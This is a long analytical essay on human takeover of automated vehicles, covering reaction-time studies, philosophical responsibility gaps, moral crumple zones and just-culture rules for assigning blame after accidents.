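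In test-track experiments that Trent Victor and colleagues published in 2018, drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for about 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders from the car had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told some of them about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object. They had seen it but had not grasped that they needed to act.

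This resembles automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence, or to take the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong. The driver's trust is understandable, since someone whose car has handled every obstacle for half an hour naturally expects it to handle the next one. A more reliable car gives the driver more evidence for that expectation and fewer chances to discover that it is wrong.

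Investigators can easily use the concept of situation awareness to blame people. Writing that an operator "lost situation awareness" mostly restates the accident. Johnsen and Park cite an analysis in which poor perception of the situation contributed to 13 of 23 accidents with offshore supply ships, apparently because of badly designed displays or insufficient training. They argue that when an operator loses awareness, investigators should examine the design. That is a sensible default, although it wouldn't excuse a ship's officer who lost awareness because they were watching a film.

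### How long drivers take

The largest collection of takeover experiments is a meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, which combines the results of 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In a typical experiment, the participant sits in a simulator, perhaps playing a game or reading a text, while the car drives itself. Then an alert sounds or a hazard appears, and the researchers measure how long the person takes to brake, steer or press a button.

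The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown, so its members had no reason to hurry. Drivers who have more time use more of it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so a long takeover time may show that they were careful.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which gives a better idea of causes.

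| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and without a task | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic, compared with none | +0.49 seconds |
| A visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 seconds |
| An alert, compared with no alert | −0.58 seconds |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 second |
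| Alert by sound or vibration, compared with a visual alert only | −1.41 seconds |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, and sound or vibration come from only a few studies. Age made no consistent difference, even though some experiments compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older drivers may make up for slower reactions by being more cautious.

Average takeover times are a poor guide to safety because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles and stress that a small but significant share of drivers need far longer than the average. In one experiment they describe, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. A driver two standard deviations slower would take about 8 seconds.

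The published averages also leave out the cases where someone did not react at all. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to work out how likely a crash is or how much warning is safe, since a crash may come from a very rare case, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

Another weakness is that only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car. People might take over faster on real roads because the danger is real, or slower because they are not waiting for an experimenter to surprise them. Liang and colleagues report data on 1,143 takeovers, with average times ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds across four manufacturers. These times are mostly shorter than those in the simulators, but the manufacturers' drivers presumably know the system well and expect it to fail, unlike ordinary drivers.

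### From seconds to metres

At 110 km/h a car travels 30.6 metres per second, or about 92 metres in 3 seconds and 306 metres in 10. It travels 83 metres in the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, and another 41 metres if the driver is holding a phone. The slow reader who needs 8 seconds would travel about 245 metres. In each case the car covers this distance before the driver has done much, and it still has to slow down or change lanes.

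International rules for Level 3 driving allow for this. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car in its lane and ask the driver to take over when they reach their limits. After the request, the car must wait at least 10 seconds before it starts slowing to a stop, except after a severe failure. Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time in the experiments and would be enough for the slow reader. A review that Zhang and colleagues cite also concluded that 10 seconds seems adequate, although the driver's state and the traffic make a difference. A sleeping driver may miss the request, but the car will then try to stop.

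The regulation's 10 seconds help only if the car detects that the driver needs to take over. If a Level 2 car fails to detect a trailer, it issues no takeover request, and the driver has only the time between the trailer becoming visible and the car reaching it.

The van supervisor was in the same position. A statistical model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to their data can give a rough estimate of how long she would have needed to respond. It yields an average of 1.8 seconds in an urgent situation for a person who is already monitoring the road, has no other task and gets no alert, or 2.2 seconds if that person also has to take other traffic into account. At 40 km/h the van covers 20 metres in 1.8 seconds, and it was only about 22 metres from the man when anyone could first have noticed the mistake. With the first estimate, an average attentive person would have touched the brake about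 two metres before reaching him, and with the second, not before the impact. Stopping from that speed takes about nine metres of hard braking on a dry road.

The estimate is crude, since it comes mostly from simulators and describes an average. Some people would have reacted faster, as the supervisor in the earlier van seems to have done. But the company had created a setup in which an ordinary, attentive employee would usually fail to brake in time, so her late braking is almost no evidence that she was distracted.

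### Quick takeovers can be bad ones

Researchers commonly measure takeover time up to the point when the driver has turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. A driver can do either before she understands what is happening.

In *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, Banks, Shaw and Large report that drivers can need 35 to 40 seconds after a takeover before they steer steadily again. At 110 km/h, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time. They also describe an experiment with warnings of 4, 6 and 8 seconds. Drivers who had 8 seconds performed about as well as people who had been driving by hand all along.

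*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links shorter takeover times to harder braking and steering, more drifting in the lane and moderately higher crash rates. This does not show that reacting quickly causes crashes, because drivers react quickly when a collision is close, and a close collision is more likely to happen and harder to avoid smoothly. Still, a carmaker that reports a one-second takeover time hasn't shown that its drivers are safe.

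The two meta-analyses conflict on how urgency and traffic affect takeover time, so it would be unwise to design a car around either set of results. In the larger one, drivers took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly in traffic, while the 51-study review reports the opposite for both. Differences in how the experiments define urgency and traffic may explain the conflict.

Studies agree more closely that drivers need enough time. Meta-analyses by several groups, including *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2020), found that the time available affects how well drivers take over. Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers improve as the available time exceeds what the driver needs, but get worse again when it is far too long. A driver who gets a request long before anything happens may take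 it for a false alarm and ignore it.

### Feeling in control

A small experiment gives some reason to doubt that people can tell when they are too far out of the loop to intervene. If they could tell, they could at least protect themselves by switching the automation off.

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers in a virtual-reality simulator. The car kept to 50 km/h by itself and helped to steer while the driver overtook slower traffic on a two-way road. In every automated run, the car silently failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards him. In some runs, the driver and the automation pushed on the steering wheel at the same time, which is called shared control. In others, which used traded control, only one of them steered at a time, and the driver could take over by pushing the wheel.

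Drivers reacted considerably faster with shared control and kept a larger safety margin from the motorcyclist. This fits Bainbridge's argument, since a driver already doing part of the steering has less to catch up on.

After each run, the drivers rated how much control they felt they had. George and colleagues had expected drivers who reacted faster to report more control, but those who reacted more slowly tended to report more. They may have felt confident enough to wait, though the data cannot show whether that is the reason. Whatever the reason, a company should not treat drivers' survey reports of feeling in control as evidence that they could step in.

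George and colleagues rightly call their results preliminary. All the participants were aged 23 to 36 and came from the Delft University community. They knew that the automation might make mistakes, and it did in every automated run. An ordinary driver encounters a mistake after weeks without trouble, so the experiment probably overstates how prepared people are.

### Two minutes or ten

Johnsen and Park give much longer times. They say that an operator typically needs 2 to 10 minutes to handle an unexpected situation, and that nobody should blame operators who had less than 3 to 10 minutes to understand a new one. If these times applied to driving, a driver could not take back control in time to avoid a stopped trailer. A car at 110 km/h covers 3.7 kilometres in 2 minutes and 18 in 10, and no car could warn of a trailer that far ahead.

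The 10-minute figure comes from EEMUA 191, an industry guideline for alarm systems, which specifies that an operator can handle six high-priority alarms an hour, or one every 10 minutes. This workload limit is meant to keep alarms from overwhelming operators. It is not a measurement of how long operators take to understand an emergency.

The 2 minutes come from the airliner that lost both engines to a flock of birds in 2009 and landed on the Hudson River. Johnsen and Park say its pilots took 2 minutes to decide what to do, which they consider an exceptional minimum because the pilots were very experienced and had an excellent cockpit. But one famous success is weak evidence for a minimum. The pilots also had to choose between several places to land while flying an aircraft that could not stop, which is a much harder decision than whether to brake.

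Johnsen and Park add that radar systems for avoiding collisions at sea need 1 to 3 minutes to identify a problem, a figure that applies mainly to ships and radar.

They concede in passing that driving is more structured than the situations they have in mind, which is the main reason their figures do not transfer to it. A driver who sees a trailer in her lane has to brake or steer. She has practised both for years and does not have to diagnose anything first. The experiments show that people can begin to do this within a few seconds. If drivers were blameless whenever they had less than 3 minutes to respond, even a driver who hit a pedestrian while texting would not be at fault.

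The figures are more plausible for people who have to find out what is wrong before they can act, such as a control-room operator facing a dozen alarms or a remote assistant who gets a call from a van that has stopped somewhere she has never seen. The assistant needs to know where the van is, what is around it and why it stopped. It is reasonable to allow her minutes for this, because in ten seconds she could only guess.

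### Better alerts, monitoring and training

Some measures by carmakers clearly help drivers take back control. Drivers respond faster to an alert they hear or feel than to a light on the dashboard. Zhang and colleagues also recommend that drivers not hold devices when they might have to take over urgently, and suggest that a mounted screen might be safer. Both measures are inexpensive, but neither helps when the car does not detect its own failure, because nothing then triggers the alert.

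Monitoring the driver is meant to cover that case. A camera can detect that she is looking at her lap, and the car can remind her to watch the road. This is useful, because a driver who never looks up has no chance of taking over in time. But drivers crashed on the test track even though such reminders had already got them to watch the road. Monitoring does not stop a driver from watching the road and waiting for the car to brake.

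Training might help. In the experiments, drivers took over about a second faster the second time than the first, and a car at 110 km/h travels 31 metres in a second. Some of this gain may come from drivers expecting another surprise within the hour, in which case that part would wear off by the following week. Bainbridge suggested that operators should control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. She also noted that a trainer cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies. Airlines can require regular simulator practice, but it's hard to imagine a carmaker requiring it of its customers.

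Liang and colleagues propose that the car adapt its warning time to the driver. It would predict how long that person needs to take over at that moment, add a buffer, and ask them to take over that far in advance. Someone who is texting would get more warning than someone who is watching the road. The idea is promising but still needs testing, and it depends on sensors detecting hazards early enough. Zhang and colleagues also expect more from longer-range sensors, and from vehicles that warn each other, than from better alarms.

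### Removing the duty to take over

The more radical reply is to stop relying on takeovers, which Bainbridge accepted for the fastest failures. She wrote that a process that can go wrong within seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response, however expensive. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. For slower failures, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they are automatic. She thought a person could work out what was happening and shut the process down by hand only if the shutdown could safely wait several minutes.

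By this standard, most emergencies in which drivers are supposed to take over happen too fast for them. Unlike an aircraft, a car can usually stop, so a Level 4 car has to reach a safe stop by itself. The person's job then begins after the car has stopped, when she has time to think. Stopping can also be dangerous, particularly in the fast lane of a motorway.

Banks and colleagues draw a different conclusion. They accept that automation will bring its full benefits only when the driver has no part in driving, but they think this is a long way off and that the driver must stay in the loop at all times until then. Even so, both positions rule out an arrangement in which the driver does nothing for a long time and then suddenly has to take full control. Shared control would avoid this by keeping her involved throughout, while a safe automatic stop would mean she didn't have to take over.

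Taking people out also has a downside. *The ironies of human factors (2025)* argues that the variability of human behaviour, which engineers tend to regard as a source of error, is an indispensable asset. People improvise, and they sometimes catch failures that no designer foresaw, as the supervisor in the earlier van did by braking in time. A company that removes its supervisors because they often fail will also lose their successes, and may not learn that those successes happened.

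Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how well the machine detects its own failures. A van can stop if it detects that it has lost track of its position. In the invented case, the van did not detect its mistake, so neither an alert nor an automatic stop would have helped the man it hit. An independent sensor might have detected the mistake.

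## Who is responsible when control was partial

An attentive person in the van supervisor's seat would usually have braked too late. If that is a reason not to blame her, who is to blame instead? Some philosophers think that nobody is to blame for certain accidents. Other researchers worry more that people will blame the supervisor anyway.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. The maker states what a machine will do, and whoever uses it as described accepts responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because nobody who lights a candle expects it to explode.

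A machine that keeps learning while it works upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command to go there. The programmer wrote a sensible algorithm, and the rover applied it to pictures it took after landing. The argument runs roughly like this:

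1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it and could foresee it.
2. When a machine learns as it operates, neither its makers nor its operators can sufficiently foresee or control some of what it does.
3. Blaming the machine itself makes no sense.
4. So some harms will have no one to blame.

Matthias supports the claim about lost control with a short history of programming. A programmer who writes every instruction can find and fix every error. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that nobody can read directly, so people can only test it and watch what it does. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, reduces control further because the system has to make mistakes to learn. A supervisor can't always catch these mistakes. One of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places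 without an experienced pathologist, where requiring a pathologist to check each result would defeat the purpose. He concludes that society must either do without such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a new way to address the responsibility gap.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow describes an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks whether the programmers, the commander or the aircraft itself could be blamed. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and if it has learned from experience, blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. Sparrow thinks that once a weapon really chooses its own targets, its commander is no longer like one who fires artillery and accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong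 place. The aircraft could be punished only if it could suffer, and in a way that people would find morally compelling.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not control them but not mature enough to be responsible themselves. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Using these weapons would therefore be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame. His argument is about future weapons, since he thought those of 2007 were still much like other long-range weapons that sometimes miss.

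### How wide the gap is

Matthias's argument is weakest in what it requires people to foresee. Matthias mentions that a manufacturer might know that 97% of its lifts work almost perfectly, but says this does not help to settle responsibility because an error is still possible. Yet people are often responsible for risks whose exact result they could not predict. A man who fires a gun into a crowd is responsible for the injuries even though he did not know whom he would hit. A company that knows its vans sometimes misclassify pedestrians as parts of lorries knows enough to decide whether to send them out.

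The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich disputes the claim about control, arguing that commanders do control whether autonomous weapons inflict harm and that being in command can make a person responsible. His argument applies well to the van company's managers, who could have kept every van in the depot, but less well to a commander who had excellent evidence that the weapon would spare surrendering soldiers. That commander is responsible for sending the weapon, but it seems harsh to blame him for the massacre as if he had ordered it.

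Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, because he sees responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machines. After an accident, people can demand an explanation, an apology or a change in how a company works without finding a culprit. That seems right, but it shows only that people can still respond when nobody deserves blame. Peter Königs asks those who believe in responsibility gaps to say exactly when they occur and why they would matter.

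Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that no one may be to blame for some of the harms machines cause, but deny that this is new. A bridge can collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and people accept this if the builders made failure as unlikely as they could. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that this comes close to assuming what needs to be proved. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but it is far from clear what it means for a system that learns and that several companies built together. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, likewise find little agreement on good practice for making machine learning safe. Still, this problem looks temporary, because regulators can set a standard of care before they understand every detail of a machine, and a company that ignores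 it is then to blame.

John Danaher goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. People sometimes face tragic choices in which they will wrong someone whatever they do, and leaving the choice to a machine could spare them part of the burden. This argument has some appeal when deciding which of two patients gets the last ventilator, but none in the case of the van, where nobody had to choose between two terrible options. Ryan and colleagues reject a similar argument by the philosopher Munch, that gaps protect individuals from unfair blame. They want clear responsibilities because unclear ones expose individuals to such blame and make it harder to learn from mistakes.

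So there are probably harms for which nobody is to blame, but fewer than Matthias's argument suggests. They are the harms that happen even though everyone involved has taken reasonable care. The invented crash isn't one of them, because the company had known about the fault for four weeks.

### Four kinds of gap

Even where someone deserves blame, other kinds of responsibility may be missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four.

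| Gap | What is missing | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for a wrong | An avoidable crash that no individual could predict or prevent |
| Moral accountability | Anyone able to explain their actions to those affected | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a computer-aided diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Officials able to explain their decisions to a public forum | A government that relies on a private company's AI system |
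| Active responsibility | People who see it as their duty to prevent harm, and can do so | Engineers or managers who look only at technical benefits |

Culpability gaps matter partly because people who can expect a legitimate excuse have less incentive to be careful. Victims may also be less likely to get compensation. Large organisations can create these gaps as well as learning machines, because so many people contribute to a result that it can be hard to hold any of them responsible. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. AI makes it worse by adding suppliers of software and data, and by making some decisions hard for anyone to explain.

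Even if a court finds the van company guilty, the company could leave the other three gaps open. If its engineers cannot say why the software mistook a man for part of a lorry, the injured man will still have no explanation. If the city council licensed the vans based on tests the company keeps secret, the council cannot explain that decision to residents. And the engineer who logged the first fault may have thought warning the supervisors was somebody else's job.

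Active responsibility can fail either because people do not recognize a duty or because they are unable to fulfill it. A manager may believe she has no duty to reduce the harm her product does. Soldiers may know the laws of war but still break them because they lack training or cannot resist pressure from above. Reminding the manager of her duty might change what she does, but it would do little for the soldiers.

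Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that either a technical or a legal fix will be enough, and propose meaningful human control as the broader remedy. Software that explains its decisions does not give anyone a reason to ask for the explanation, and a liability law can compensate the victim without changing how engineers work. The tracing condition of meaningful human control helps most if the person who meets it accepts that role before an accident.

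### When blame lands on the nearest person

Blame may also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which is built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, who takes the blame despite having had little control. This may happen by accident or intentionally.

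Her main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and jammed open, letting water drain out. Backup pipes could not replace it because somebody had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. Faced with many alarms at once, the operators concluded that the system had too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

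The operators at Three Mile Island clearly made the accident worse. But no instrument directly showed them the water level in the reactor core, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had known for weeks that a pipe was causing trouble and had not shut the reactor down. They had also told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Yet less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The presidential commission described the plant's wider problems, but it also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish makes a similar case about the pilots of Air France 447, which crashed in 2009.

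"Human error" is an odd label here, because humans also designed the control room and ignored the pipe. Their decisions came earlier and were less visible.

JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023) discusses two cases in which prosecutors charged people who had been supervising automated cars, on the theory that the driver had ultimate responsibility. The article criticizes the prosecutors for ignoring automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. That tendency may still have helped the drivers avoid jail.

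A responsibility gap and a moral crumple zone can occur in the same accident, because someone can receive blame even when nobody deserves it. Suppose the van's fault had been entirely new, and the company had tested its software and trained its staff as well as anyone could ask. Nobody would then deserve blame for the man's broken hip. If the newspapers still blamed the supervisor, there would be both a culpability gap and a moral crumple zone. The gap may help to cause the crumple zone, because people who are angry about an injury may settle for a scapegoat when they can't find a culprit.

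There is no culpability gap in the crash as originally described. If the company fires the supervisor and keeps quiet about the earlier report, it makes the person in the van look like the only one at fault. When managers deserve blame, investigators should keep investigating after they have found the operator, but when nobody does, people should stop looking for a culprit and care for the victim.

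### How people assign blame

Elish's cases show that operators sometimes take too much of the blame, but not how common this is. Experiments can help. Researchers change one detail of a story and ask people to judge it.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad et al. (2020) had people read stories about cars with two drivers. One drove, and the other watched and could intervene. Either could be a human or a machine, and a pedestrian died in every story. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100. For a machine driver, they rated either the car or the company that designed it.

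When only one driver made a mistake, readers mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. In the first study, with 786 people, a driver who wrongly swerved into the pedestrian scored about 64 points higher for blame than one who had kept the car on a safe course, and the researchers found no reliable difference between human and machine drivers.

Participants favoured the machine when both drivers erred, one by heading for the pedestrian and the other by failing to step in. In these cases, humans scored about 17 points higher than machines in each of the first two studies. The presence of a human also lowered the machine's score.

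| Who drove | Who could intervene | Machine's score, study 1 (786 people) | Machine's score, study 2 (382 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Nobody | not included | 75.6 |
| Machine | Machine | 68.0 | not included |
| Machine | Human | 57.2 | 59.5 |
| Human | Machine | 53.4 | 48.5 |

In the second study, adding a human supervisor to a self-driving car lowered the machine's blame score by about 16 points, even though the machine made the same mistake. A company could therefore shed some blame by adding a supervisor, whether or not that person could realistically prevent anything. Awad and Levine worry that juries will under-react to faulty machines for this reason, and suggest that national safety rules might work better than lawsuits.

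The size of the effect is uncertain. It fell to 3.6 points in a third study, with 389 people, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. Two more studies found differences of 10.7 points with 375 people and 2.6 points with 2,000. The largest sample produced the smallest difference, which is a good reason not to base policy on the 17-point result.

These stories also leave out whether the human could have done any better, which is what matters most for the van supervisor. Researchers in Delft tested this online in 2022 with 250 people, excluding 12 who failed attention checks. In each story, a car drove itself for a long time and then suddenly asked its driver, Robyn, to take over. She failed to, and the car crashed. Some readers learned that she had been paying attention, and others that she had been distracted for seconds or minutes, either by the car's entertainment system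 or by her own wandering thoughts.

The readers understood that distraction made Robyn less aware of the road and therefore less able to take over. But they rated her about 10 points more responsible on a 100-point scale when she was distracted than when she was attentive. Whether she had chosen the distraction made no detectable difference. In every version, they held her mainly responsible, and far more responsible than the car or its manufacturer.

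The researchers consider this unreasonable because the readers did not match each driver's responsibility to her ability to respond. But the readers have a point about the driver who was playing with a screen, because she made herself unable to respond, much like someone who drinks before driving. The result is more troubling for the driver whose mind wandered, since that happens to nearly everyone who watches a machine for long enough. The readers may not have known this, since the stories did not tell them how hard supervising is and most had never driven a partially automated car.

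More recent work does not support a general bias against humans. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies in which people blamed whoever had violated a norm, about equally whether it was a human or a machine. In the third study, more blame for one went with less blame for the other. These results conflict somewhat with the 17-point difference from 2020, though not necessarily with the idea of a moral crumple zone. If blame follows norms, whoever writes the norms can influence who is blamed. When a manufacturer's manual requires the driver to watch the road at all times, most drivers will eventually violate that norm, and each violation may draw some blame away from the car.

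### Judging people by results

Every story in the 2020 experiments ended in a death, so the experiments cannot show how much of the blame came from the death itself. Research on outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result rather than by what the person knew when making it, suggests that it could be a lot. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to judge decisions such as a doctor's choice to operate on a heart patient. The risks were the same in each version, but people thought less of the decision when the patient died.

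A bad result can be legitimate evidence of carelessness if little else is known, because careless people cause more accidents. But it is a bias to judge a person more harshly because of the result when you already know what she saw, knew and did.

A further problem is moral luck, which Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named in the 1970s. Suppose the supervisors of both vans were equally attentive and reacted equally fast, but in the second case the man stepped out half a second later. The first supervisor reports a close call, while the second has injured somebody. Most people feel that a person should be blamed only for what she could control, which would make the two supervisors equally to blame. But most people also treat someone who has caused an injury differently from someone who nearly did, and the criminal law often does too.

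Separating blame from other responses to harm can ease the conflict. The second supervisor will probably feel terrible and might visit the man in hospital, even though she was no more careless than her colleague. People would think her cold if she dismissed the injury as bad luck. But neither her regret nor her visit shows that she deserves punishment.

Outcome bias can also work in a company's favour. The managers' decision to leave the vans on the road was just as reckless the day before the crash, when nobody had been hurt and few people would have complained. Anyone judging the supervisor or her managers should therefore ask how they would have judged the same conduct if the man had not been hurt.

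### Matching responsibility to control

All of this supports Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' principle that people's responsibility for a system should match their ability and authority to control it. Ability covers skill, information and time, and authority means the organisation lets them act. The principle limits what the supervisor may be blamed for and places more responsibility on her managers.

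Responsibility should depend on the control people would have had if they had done their part. A person who gives up her ability to control a system, for instance by looking at her phone, should not be excused because she lacked control. Otherwise a company could escape responsibility by never testing its autonomous vans.

The principle also applies to blame and punishment but not to compensation. Ryan and colleagues note that a person can be legally liable without being at fault. A law could make the van company pay for every injury its vans cause, including those it could not have prevented. That would help victims and give the company a reason to be careful, and nobody would have to pretend that someone had done wrong.

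### A job that no one could do well

The hardest case is a supervisor whose contract says she is responsible for stopping the van whenever it is about to hit someone. She read the contract, could have taken another job, and is paid for the work. The company can argue that she has no complaint, because people can make themselves responsible for many things by promising. Some philosophers propose that a senior officer could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does.

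Her promise gives her a duty to watch the road, stay off her phone and report close calls, and she deserves blame if she neglects it. But it cannot make her reactions faster. If a lifeguard agrees to watch five beaches at once and someone drowns on one he cannot see, his agreement does not make the death his fault. A person can agree in advance to pay for a harm or resign over it, but she cannot make herself culpable for something she could not prevent.

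Her responsibility also depends on what she knew when she signed. If she understood that no one could do the job and took it anyway, she shares some responsibility for putting a dangerous van on the road. But the company will usually know much more than she does, and here it had not told her about the fault. The injured man agreed to nothing, so the company cannot use her consent as a defence against him.

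Suppose the supervisor was on her phone. The company may fairly discipline her for that. But if an attentive supervisor would also have hit the man, her discipline should be the same as for a supervisor who looked at her phone on an empty road.

It would be better to notice before the crash that the job is impossible. Ryan and colleagues propose that, while developing a system, engineers map who is responsible for which decisions, actions and omissions, along with the tasks and resources involved. They adapt an older method in which reviewers look for responsibilities that are unassigned, assigned to two people, or not communicated. At the van company, such a review would probably have found that a supervisor had a duty to brake but too little time to do it, and that nobody was responsible for deciding whether to park the vans after a report.

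## What a just culture is and where it draws the line

Employees will still make mistakes, however well a company assigns responsibilities in advance. A just culture is a way for the company to decide, after each mistake, whether to thank, retrain, discipline or dismiss someone. Most versions separate errors that deserve no punishment from conduct that does, so most of the disagreement is about where to draw the line and who should draw it.

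### The definition in European law

The best-known definition of a just culture is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014*, which governs how people in civil aviation report safety problems. Under this definition, an organisation does not punish "front-line operators or other persons" for acts, omissions or decisions that are "commensurate with their experience and training", but it does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

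"Other persons" is broad. Under the regulation, pilots and air traffic controllers must report serious events within 72 hours, and so must the people who design, build and maintain aircraft and the ground staff who fuel and load them. The regulation protects anyone mentioned in a report as well as the person who filed it, so an engineer whose mistake appears in a pilot's report has, in principle, the same protection as the pilot.

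The phrase about experience and training makes the standard depend on the person. A controller in her first month can be excused for misjudging an unusual situation that an instructor with twenty years' experience should have handled. The phrase also puts a burden on the employer, because pilots who respond clumsily to a failure their airline never trained them for have acted in line with their training. But it fits slips badly, such as when an expert presses the wrong button. Her experience should have taught her where the right one was, so she has not acted in line with it, yet this is the standard example of an honest error.

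The definition also leaves a gap between what it protects and what it excludes. A pilot who skims a checklist because he is bored falls below his training, but he is hardly grossly negligent. The regulation's detailed rules mostly protect him. An employer may not penalise staff on the basis of a report unless they either committed wilful misconduct or both severely disregarded an obvious risk and profoundly failed in their professional responsibility, which is far worse than ordinary carelessness.

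This protection covers what employers and authorities do with reports. It does not clearly stop a company from disciplining someone for something it learned another way. That would matter a lot for automated vehicles, because a camera pointed at a van's supervisor gives the company evidence without any report. People who had a duty to report and deliberately kept quiet lose their protection, and an injured person can still sue. Each aviation organisation must also write its own just culture rules after consulting staff representatives. In its evaluation of the regulation, the European Commission singles out the just culture provisions as difficult to implement.

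### Blame culture, no-blame culture and safety culture

Suppose three van supervisors each miss a hazard. One was drunk, one was texting, and one was watching the road but let her mind wander. In a blame culture, the company would punish all three for breaking the rule that supervisors must pay attention. In a no-blame culture, it would punish none of them. In a just culture, it would dismiss the drunk supervisor, probably discipline the one who was texting, and ask the third what made the job so hard.

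People can be held accountable without being blamed. In *Just culture*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker (2008) argues that blame can make people less accountable in the literal sense, because they give fewer accounts of what happened. He prefers forward-looking accountability, which focuses on what needs to change and who must change it.

Few organisations have a purely just culture or a purely blaming one. Ivaldi, Bracco and Scala's *Moving Beyond the Good, the Bad and the Ugly* describes how an aviation company can investigate an incident fairly and trace it to the way the work is organised, but still retrain the operators because reorganising costs more. Colleagues can also bring blame back by teasing anyone who files a report, even if the managers have done everything right.

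A just culture is only part of a safety culture. The aircraft maker Boeing lists it alongside informed, reporting, learning and flexible cultures. The invented van company did not punish the supervisor who reported the earlier fault, but it did not act on his report either. Treating staff fairly would not have fixed this failure to learn. European aviation law makes learning a separate duty, requiring organisations to analyse the reports they receive and correct hazards in good time.

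Boeing also cites James Reason's estimate that only 10 to 20 percent of the actions that contribute to bad events are due to individual problems such as complacency. The rest are due to problems such as poor training, misleading instructions and time pressure. The estimate supports a presumption against discipline but not much more, because it depends on someone's judgment of whether each action was the person's fault or the system's. Even complacency is debatable as an individual problem, since watching a reliable machine tends to produce it.

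### A warning that was false forty times

Suppose the van company also employs remote operators, who each watch several vans from a control centre. One of their warnings means that mud or snow may be covering a van's side sensor. The manual requires the operator to stop the van and use its cameras to inspect the sensor, which takes three minutes. This week the warning has sounded forty times, all false alarms, and checking every one would have taken an operator two hours. When it sounds again, the operator on duty silences it without checking. This time there is mud on the sensor, and the van hits a cyclist while turning and breaks her wrist.

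Many organisations would judge him with some version of the decision tree in Reason's 1997 book. Vietnam Airlines' *Just Culture decision tree for determining the culpability of unsafe acts* presents it as a structured way to decide case by case whether conduct deserves discipline. Cromie, in *Just Culture's shifting "line in the sand"*, reproduces a version for aircraft maintenance adapted from one at Qantas. An investigator using it works through roughly these questions:

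1. Did the person intend both the act and the harm? If so, it was sabotage.
2. Had the person taken an unauthorised substance? A medical condition counts in mitigation.
3. Did the person knowingly break a safe operating procedure? If so, was the procedure available, workable, intelligible and correct? If it was not, the system induced the violation. If it was, the violation may have been reckless, though the investigator also considers pressure to finish the job and whether ignoring the procedure was common practice.
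4. If the person did not knowingly break a procedure, could a peer have made the same error? If so, the error was blameless. If not, the investigator looks for gaps in training, selection or experience before calling it an error of judgement.

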